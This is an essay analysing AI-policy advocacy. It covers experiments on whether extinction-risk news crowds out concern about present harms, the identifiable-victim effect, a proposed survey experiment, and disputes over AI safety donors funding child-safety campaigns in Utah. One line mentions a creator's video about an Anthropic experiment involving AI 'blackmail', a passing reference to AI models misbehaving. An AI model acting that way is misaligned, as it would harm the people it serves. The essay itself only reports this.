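- In May, the sample was 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain.
- In June, 4,800 Americans took part in a study that repeated and refined the earlier measures.

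Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and job losses, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

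Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how far the group that read about existential risk differed from the control group. Asterisks mark differences that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if none were true.

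| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* (five-point scale) | Not measured | +0.25* (five-point); +0.31 (ten-point) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* (five-point) | Not measured | +0.12 (five-point); +0.14 (ten-point) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (ten-point) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (ten-point) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

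Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by roughly a quarter of a point out of five, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the May study, people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms as less serious by 0.42 points, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The drop did not appear in the larger June study, so it may have been chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

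Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, responded to the paper by saying that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong essay that quotes him, overstates the results in claiming that news of existential risk clearly increases concern about immediate harms. The February study supports that claim, but the effect in June was smaller and was not statistically significant after the correction. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems."

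Hoes and Gilardi showed that worry about extinction leaves worry about present harms roughly unchanged. For victims' campaigns, the reverse question matters: whether worry about present harms raises, lowers or doesn't affect worry about extinction. A commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that this is a separate question and that the answer might differ. The commenter reasoned that halting the development of superintelligence would also slow many present-day harms, but someone who thinks biased or manipulative chatbots are the real problem may settle for fixing those chatbots, which would leave the danger of a more capable model.

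Hoes and Gilardi's data could probably give a first answer to the reverse question, because one group read headlines about immediate risks and the May study also measured support for AI governance and policies. Their article concentrates on the distraction argument and does not discuss how those headlines affected that support, but they have put their data in a public archive, so a reanalysis would take little work. It would not settle the matter, because the headlines described social problems and did not mention bereaved parents, and because the fieldwork ended before Megan Garcia filed her lawsuit.

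Narayanan separates distraction in individual opinions, which the experiments measured, from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy. He does not think the evidence supports the second fear either, and says that groups focused on AI ethics and on AI safety have benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, despite their reluctance to work together. The LessWrong essay argues, without offering data, that campaigns on present-day ethical concerns have made "safety" a toxic word for the Trump administration, so officials who might listen to warnings about extinction refuse to start the conversation. If this is right, an association with present-day harm could hurt frontier measures even if every voter worried about both kinds of harm.

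### Sympathy for a named child

The hope that victims can build support for wider rules draws on the identifiable-victim effect, the psychological finding that people often give more help to one identified person than to many unnamed people in the same need.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid participants $5 for completing a survey and then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some participants read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, while others read statistics about hunger affecting millions of people in Africa. In one experiment, the Rokia group gave $2.38 on average and the statistics group gave $1.14. A group that received both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to cancel most of the sympathy Rokia's story had produced.

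In another experiment, the researchers told some participants about the effect beforehand. These participants gave less to Rokia, the child, but did not give more when shown the statistics about millions of people.

If this applied to AI, campaigners who tell a teenager's story and then widen it to a danger facing everybody might weaken sympathy for the teenager without raising much concern about the wider danger.

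Later research casts doubt on whether the effect is large enough to matter much either way. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05. At that size, about 53% of the time a randomly chosen person who had seen a single victim would be more generous than one who had seen statistics, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect was clearer when the victim was a child in poverty, shown in a photograph and not to blame for their situation.

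Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and rethinking the identifiable victim effect*, then repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people and found no effect. They also reanalysed the results Lee and Feeley had collected and found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings and leave out null ones. Participants in the 2023 study made hypothetical donations, while those in 2007 gave real money, which might explain some of the difference. But if the original finding were strong, the much larger sample should have shown some sign of it.

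Bereaved parents have influenced politics, so their influence must rest on more than this effect. The Raines brought chat logs and a lawsuit, and other parents kept returning to Washington for years. Parents can also embarrass a senator, which a leaflet about Rokia cannot do to a student deciding whether to donate from five dollars. The experiments also measured only help for the victim or for others in the same situation. For concern to carry over, people would have to support a rule that protects them from a harm the victim never suffered.

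### How a mild remedy can weaken support for a strong one

Leicht's warning that narrow fixes use up political will has some experimental backing from climate policy. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a "nudge" than when the tax was the only policy on offer. The nudge was a mild measure that signed households up to renewable energy unless they opted out.

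The researchers suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. Consistent with this, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax when they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax look less expensive. People still liked the nudge.

The climate experiments closely parallel the case of a weak chatbot law and a strong one, since both laws deal with the same problem and the weak one is cheaper. Cynthia Montoya's fear that Colorado's law would make a better one harder to pass is roughly what the experiments would predict for public opinion. The experiments also suggest that supporters of a weak law could reduce this effect by saying plainly how little the law does, although a governor at a signing ceremony has little reason to.

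The climate comparison fits frontier measures much less well. A carbon tax and a green energy default both address climate change, but age checks for chatbots do nothing about a model that helps somebody make a weapon. Measures like age checks could reduce support for frontier measures only if voters thought of AI as a single problem that politicians either had or had not dealt with.

A parent's story of AI harm can raise support for testing AI models for weapons risks only if people see some link between the two, such as a careless industry or a technology nobody controls. The more the public sees AI's dangers as one problem, the more a victim's story might build support for measures on frontier AI, and the more a narrow fix might weaken it.

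### Whether people see AI as one problem

The survey evidence on whether concern carries over is mixed. Hoes and Gilardi analysed which answers went together and found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups. So people do distinguish between them, at least when a questionnaire lists them separately.

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, found more of a connection. They asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 risks, from bias and loss of privacy to the collapse of civilisation. Voters who thought a financial meltdown was likely also tended to think catastrophic risks were likely (correlation above 0.5). Voters also linked misuse of AI to political and economic dangers, and those dangers to catastrophe. Researchers more often treated these as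 separate possibilities. If the voters' pattern is typical, ordinary people connect one AI danger with another more readily than experts do.

Trippenbach and colleagues describe something similar in a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). The foundation sorted respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes. In one group, the "World Guardians", 57% worried about AI making decisions in war and 49% about AI replacing human relationships. This group was also the most likely to say there was too little regulation (60%). But the researchers singled it out because its members worried about AI and were politically active, so its answers are a poor guide to everyone else's views.

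Correlations like these cannot show that one worry caused another. People who distrust technology companies, or who give every risk on a questionnaire a high rating, will appear concerned about all of them. The usual lists of risks also leave out chatbots that encourage a child's suicide, which is the concern victims' campaigns depend on.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* and the Seismic researchers disagree about the trend in concern, though both cite the foundation's survey. The forum essay reports that worry about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues report that such concern has held steady at about 60%. The two figures presumably come from different questions, and the change in wording evidently affected the answers more than two years of news did.

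*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether perceived risk and trust predict support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. People who saw more risk were more likely to support both. This makes it more believable that anything that raises a person's general sense of AI's danger might also raise their support for strict rules. The earlier step in the case for carry-over, that a teenager's death raises that general sense of danger, remains untested.

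Support for strict AI rules is already so high that victims' stories have little room to raise it. In a late-2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults, reported in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. Yet Britain still had no law on powerful models, so general agreement was not enough to produce one. The low priority people give AI may explain why. In the Seismic survey, people ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among the most important problems facing them. If victims' stories help frontier measures, they are more likely to do so by raising the priority people give AI than by increasing the number who agree.

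### An experiment that could settle the question

*The As-If Machine* (2026) provides a model for the missing experiment from another field. It describes a study of how to make Americans care about cuts to science funding, whose effects are hard to see. One group spent about six minutes working with an AI system on a personal story in which they wait 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. A second group read about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third worked with the AI system on a story unrelated to policy. The researchers then measured how close the issue felt and how much people supported science funding.

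The second group resembles the audience of a victims' campaign, since its members read about one child and then answered questions about a policy. The third group lets researchers separate the effect of the story from the effect of taking part in a study. A version of the experiment for AI would need five groups.

| What the group reads | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| An unrelated article of the same length | The starting level of support |
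| The story of a teenager who died after using a chatbot, told soberly and with the family's consent | Whether a victim's story changes support for frontier measures |
| The same story, with a passage arguing that companies that skip tests for children's safety may skip tests for weapons risk | Whether campaigners have to spell out the link |
| The same story, with news that the state has just required crisis referrals and parental controls | Whether a narrow fix reduces support for frontier measures |
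| A warning from AI researchers about catastrophe, with no victim | Whether a direct appeal works better |

Everyone would then rate a chatbot law and a frontier law separately. The question about the frontier law would need to describe its exact provisions, such as outside audits and a power to block the release of models that pose a weapons risk, and its likely costs. A vague question about "AI safety" would repeat the problem with the Utah poll that asked about critical risks and children in one question. Participants would also rank AI catastrophe among other national issues, because agreement with the law may already be too high to rise much.

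The most revealing measure would be a choice between two real petitions, one for the chatbot law and one for the frontier law. Participants could sign one or neither. Suppose that among 100 people who read the unrelated article, 20 signed the chatbot petition and 10 signed the frontier one. If the numbers were 35 and 16 among 100 people who read the victim's story, concern would have carried over. If they were 35 and 10, the story would have raised support for children's safety but not for frontier measures. If they were 40 and 5, the story would have redirected people from the frontier law to the chatbot law.

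Such a choice would make the two causes compete, which they don't always do in politics, so the researchers should let another random half of the participants sign both. If the story raised the number of signatures for frontier measures only among people who could sign both, victims' campaigns would help those measures when legislators had time for two bills and hurt them when they had time for one.

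Effects of this kind are probably small, so the samples would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 55%, researchers need about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 8,000 for all five, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three studies. Detecting a difference between groups in how much the story matters would take more people. Social Change Lab budgeted about $13,000 for recruiting participants to its experiments, so organizations that spend money on campaigns could easily afford the cost.

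The researchers should ask the same questions again some weeks later. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions straight after people had read the headlines, and an effect that fades within two weeks would not help a bill that takes two years to pass. But reading about a case once probably has less effect than seeing it stay in the news for a year, as Adam Raine's has.

Even a clear result would apply only to public opinion, which does not always lead to legislation. Utah's leaders let HB 286 die although most voters supported safety rules, and the Senate's talks on frontier AI stalled when public alarm was highest. Researchers could run the same experiment with state legislators and their staff, much as Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein included people involved in policymaking. The sample would be too small to detect a modest change, but it would include the people whose votes the campaigns want to win.

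## The charge that child safety is a front for the AI safety movement

None of these experiments tested how people react when they learn that a group with a different aim paid to spread a victim's story. Opponents of AI regulation clearly think such funding matters. They say donors who fear an AI catastrophe use children's safety to pass rules on frontier models that they could not pass openly. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made a broader version of this charge when he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's hostility to AI (reported in Roytburg 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

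### The accusations about Utah

The fullest version of the charge is *The AI Safety Racket*, published in Jordan Schachtel's newsletter, The Dossier. *The AI Safety Racket* blames a network tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, for Utah's HB 286, the failed bill that covered both child safety and catastrophic risk. On this account, the network found a Republican sponsor, hired Republican lobbyists and used child safety as "window dressing" for a law on frontier AI.

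Many of the details are accurate. The Washington Examiner reported that Encode gave $10,000 to Doug Fiefia's campaign on 14 January 2026, shortly before he introduced the bill. The Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, as a lobbyist. The two groups commissioned a favourable poll, and Encode paid for mass texts that used the results to urge voters to contact their representatives. Neither group disputed these details in the replies the newspaper printed.

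The donation probably didn't prompt the bill, since one of the Secure AI Project's analysts had registered as a Utah lobbyist the previous October, and TechBuzz News (2026) reported at the bill's launch that the group had helped shape it. Voters should still know about a gift to a candidate who is about to introduce the donor's bill. The Dossier is less reliable on the texts. It says Encode presented opposition to the bill as an "attack on children", but the Examiner describes a complaint that "an unelected White House bureaucrat" was overriding the people of Utah.

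The Utah Legislature's text of the bill opens by describing an act on transparency and whistleblower protections "for frontier artificial intelligence models", so the bill's purpose was not hidden. Its child safety provisions were also real, as Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* argues in defence of the bill. They imposed a legal duty, which sponsors would not have needed if they had wanted only a sympathetic label.

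The publicity emphasized children more than the bill did. The launch announcement in Utah Policy put children first in its headline, and Encode's statement there dealt only with families. Legislators could easily see that the bill covered frontier AI, but a voter who received a text message about it might not have known that.

The Dossier also includes Joseph Gordon-Levitt in the network, because he spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2017 and his wife had served on the board of a related charity. A more direct connection is that the Future of Life Institute, which also funds Encode, lists a 2025 grant to HITRECORD, Gordon-Levitt's media company, for content on AI safety and risks. He had supported SB 1047 because of catastrophic risks, so when he told Utah legislators that he was there as a father, he was probably giving only one of his reasons.

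Encode and the Secure AI Project also worked together in other Republican states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reports that the two groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March. In Tennessee they run a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which gives a national campaign a local name and is the closest either came to setting up a front.

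### Which donors paid

The Dossier traces the money to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and large Democratic donor. His main philanthropy, formerly Open Philanthropy, is now called Coefficient Giving. Published grant records support that claim for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, but they point more clearly to Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, as the source of the Utah campaign's money.

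| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | Open Philanthropy | About $12.5 million in four grants | October 2023 |
| CAIS and its lobbying arm | Tallinn | $289,000 and $772,000 | 2025 |
| Encode | Tallinn | $516,000 | 2025 |
| Encode | Future of Life Institute | $250,000 | February 2025 |
| Secure AI Project | Tallinn | $383,000 | 2025 |

The first row is the sum of the grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022). Tallinn's figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which lists recommended sums and warns that some may never become grants. Encode's other grant is listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025). The Dossier says that Moskovitz's network funds the Future of Life Institute in turn, but Open Philanthropy's latest listed grant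 to the institute was $176,000 in 2020.

Encode names both funders on its donations page. It refuses money from companies and from executives at frontier AI developers, but accepts donations from their ordinary employees and doesn't exclude investors. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. This gives some support to the complaint that Anthropic's backers fund advocacy for rules Anthropic favours, although those rules would bind Anthropic too. The Secure AI Project does not publish its donors, so Tallinn's announcement may show only part of the group's income.

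### Humans First

Humans First campaigns for AI regulation among conservatives. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses two CAIS employees of creating the group and disguising it as a popular uprising.

Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* confirms that the two employees incorporated Humans First in January 2026 and that CAIS lent it money to start, so the group was not a spontaneous uprising. Its chair, Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, said the group had not yet repaid the loan and would not say how large it was. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she had earlier denied taking any money from Moskovitz and said he had not given to CAIS for several years. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) supports the second claim.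 It describes the last payment as about one year of support, and Humans First did not exist until more than two years later.

Both sides of this dispute have interests. Transformer describes Schachtel as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action and counts him among the "accelerationists", who want few limits on AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which is also relevant to its case for carry-over.

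Humans First publicly stated the aim it was supposedly using child safety to hide. Its May 2026 letter, signed by more than 60 of Trump's allies, asked him to require approval of "potentially dangerous frontier AI systems before they are deployed", according to Axios. Kremer says that stories of children manipulated by chatbots, and of adults whom chatbots helped to commit crimes or take their own lives, drew her to the cause. If so, she is a rare campaigner who describes her own concern about present-day harm leading to concern about catastrophic risk. However, people from the AI safety movement recruited her for a group that already had the letter's aim, so her job may explain the letter as well as the stories do.

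### Paying online creators

AI safety groups also pay people with large online audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week programme, the Frame Fellowship, whose members had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, from workplace automation to catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million.

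Many of these videos are about extinction, so they don't fit the charge that the movement uses child safety as a front, but they have other problems. Drew Spartz, who makes videos on AI risk, told the fellows that his video about an Anthropic experiment had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. Hank Green, whose science channel carried a ControlAI sponsorship, leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone.

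ControlAI and Green acknowledged the sponsorship. It is less clear what viewers learned about the other arrangements. A sponsored video has an obvious place for a label, but a fellowship affects weeks of posts that look like the creator's own choice of subject. Unless the creator mentions the fellowship, viewers can't tell that it required most of those posts to be about AI.

The industry's allies have done worse. *The Influence Machine*, which retells a WIRED investigation, describes how Build American AI, a nonprofit funded by the super PAC Leading the Future, paid lifestyle and family influencers with left-leaning audiences to promote American AI without disclosing the payments. Obsolete reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the super PAC's donors, though OpenAI told WIRED that it had supported neither group.

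The comparison is less favorable to the safety side on election money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that Leading the Future names all its donors, while its opponents route money through a type of nonprofit that can keep donors secret.

### Shared remedies and ordinary coalitions

The groups' first reply is that children and the wider public need protection from the same companies, and partly by the same means. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told the Examiner that the group was proud to help legislators protect "children and the public from risks of severe harm from advanced AI". A duty to publish safety plans, as in HB 286, could protect both, which explains why one bill might cover them but not why a campaign would mention mainly one.

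They also reply that coalitions between very different groups are normal in politics. Encode points out that it worked with Ted Cruz and the Trump administration on the Take It Down Act. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include Megan Garcia's Blessed Mother Family Foundation and David's Legacy Foundation, which Maurine Molak's family set up after her son's death. The declaration publicly lists them alongside the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

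Grants complicate this reply because they can make an ally look more independent than it is. The Future of Life Institute has publicly invited proposals to work with particular professional, demographic and religious groups. It also awarded $550,000 to the Institute for Family Studies for a project on AI and families, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). The family institute produced a Utah poll that found strong support for fining AI companies, and one of its staff argued for limits on federal preemption. Conservatives who defend families have their own reasons for both positions, and the grant does not show that the poll was slanted. But readers should know about the grant before they treat the two institutes as independent of each other.

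### Industry money and children's groups

The same questions apply to AI companies: who is paying, do they admit it, and does the rule they want match the concern they express? OpenAI has been open about its grants. *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* commits $2 million to a research network in November 2026, partly for tools to measure AI's risks to young people. OpenAI also shared €500,000 among 12 organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The recipients may do useful work, but families are suing OpenAI over their children's deaths, and the company is now paying to develop measurements that regulators may use to judge it.

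In *Open Secrets*, Wilkins accuses OpenAI of using the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition as a front, partly to prevent stricter state laws. That motive is an inference, but OpenAI does have an interest in mild national rules. Critics thus suspect safety donors of using children to get rules that reach far beyond children, while they suspect companies of using them to get rules limited to protecting children.

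### Why Leicht opposes a mass movement

Months before Humans First launched, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would fail the people who built it. He does not accuse anyone of deceiving families.

Leicht thinks that too few people will join out of fear of losing control of AI, so organisers must recruit those already angry about jobs, the environment or large technology firms. Members commit to specific demands and tend to see any change as betrayal, but useful demands on frontier AI change quickly. His example is a movement founded to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Two years later, that demand would have been unworkable. When leaders cannot offer a clear goal or visible progress, the grievances that brought people in come to drive the movement.

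The damage would then spread to existing support. Leicht credits the Senate's rejection of the 2025 moratorium partly to opposition that senators believed was genuine. Politicians care about a few thousand campaigners mainly as a sign of what many more voters feel. Once they know that donors built the group, they can discount it, and perhaps also dismiss concern that donors did nothing to prompt.

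Experts would also lose standing, because the public sees protests more often than research papers. Leicht cites research on "radical flanks" suggesting that militant groups can help moderates when people see the two as clearly separate, which is difficult when they share funders. Opponents already fail to distinguish the two. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

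Humans First has followed much of this course. It launched as a nonpartisan group in March 2026, became a conservative one in April and by July was organising protests against data centres. Transformer's reporter met more than 30 people at a protest in New Jersey, and most of those interviewed knew little about Humans First except its name. They were genuine protesters, but they were there to oppose a local building project. The May letter shows that the group had not abandoned frontier AI as an issue.

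Leicht prefers narrow groups, and his model was Encode, which has its base among young people. Encode then faced much the same accusation in Utah as Humans First did nationally. A narrow group that accepts money from the best-known safety donors seems to be exposed to the charge too.

Some campaigners think caution is the greater danger. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded part of the field, given how little time may remain to slow AI down. If that is right, a flawed movement could be better than none. But Leicht argues that a badly built movement would weaken the support the field already has.

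### When it is fair to enlist a bereaved parent

The Dossier mentions Utah's parents mainly as people whom the network "mobilized", which is unfair to them. Jennie DeSerio, for one, chose to campaign for a bill that would not have covered her son's case. Adults who suffer a loss can draw political lessons that go beyond their own case.

Enlisting a parent becomes unfair when the parent does not know what the partner wants. A reasonable test is whether the group would tell the parent what it tells its donors. If John Sherman of the AI Risk Network asks a mother to speak about chatbots, he should first tell her that his main concern is existential risk, as he has said publicly. She should also know:

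- who funds the group, and what it would still want if chatbots were safe for children
- which parts of the bill would have applied to her own child
- which parts the group would give up to get the rest passed
- where her story will appear, and how she can withdraw it

A group can't predict everything negotiators will demand, but it can promise a parent that it will consult her before agreeing to drop the children's provisions from a bill. Without that promise, she could spend months supporting the bill and then find that it no longer does anything for families like hers.

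Once a story is public, people can also use it without asking. Fiefia told the Utah House about Adam Raine while arguing for HB 286, and it is unclear whether the family knew beforehand. The Raines had made their son's death public and wanted it to lead to new laws, so they may have welcomed the speech. But supporting rules on ChatGPT did not mean they supported every AI bill, and it would have been easy to ask them first.

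Slow Tech Revolution, a newsletter whose writer testified in Colorado, says lawmakers urge survivor families to keep sharing their stories, use the stories in speeches and campaign advertisements, and then vote for weak bills while accepting donations from technology companies. "This is exploitation at its finest," the newsletter says. "We're sick of sharing our stories over and over". This is one advocate's account, and the anger is aimed at legislators, not at AI safety groups. But any campaign that values a family's testimony more than its judgement could provoke the same anger.

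The writer wants the families to have more influence, and complains that Colorado's sponsors never brought Cynthia Montoya into the conversation about the bill. Encode says it worked with survivor parents in Utah to help craft policy. If those parents could change the text, Encode gave them more influence than Colorado's sponsors gave Montoya.

### What disclosure would and would not cure

Some fixes are easy. The Secure AI Project could publish its donors, and Humans First could say how much it owes CAIS. Texts, local groups and fellowship videos could name their funders. Voters would then know that a poll came from the bill's supporters, and critics would lose their best argument, that the groups have something to hide.

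Disclosing funders would not end the attacks, since The Dossier built much of its case from public facts. Encode names its funders and became a target anyway. Disclosure may even hurt groups in Washington. Leicht reports that senior officials there watch the funding of AI safety groups and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the main donors. That gives groups a reason to hide their funding, though being exposed later would hurt them more.

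A funding label also can't show whether a campaigner cares about children or give a family any say in what happens to the bill.
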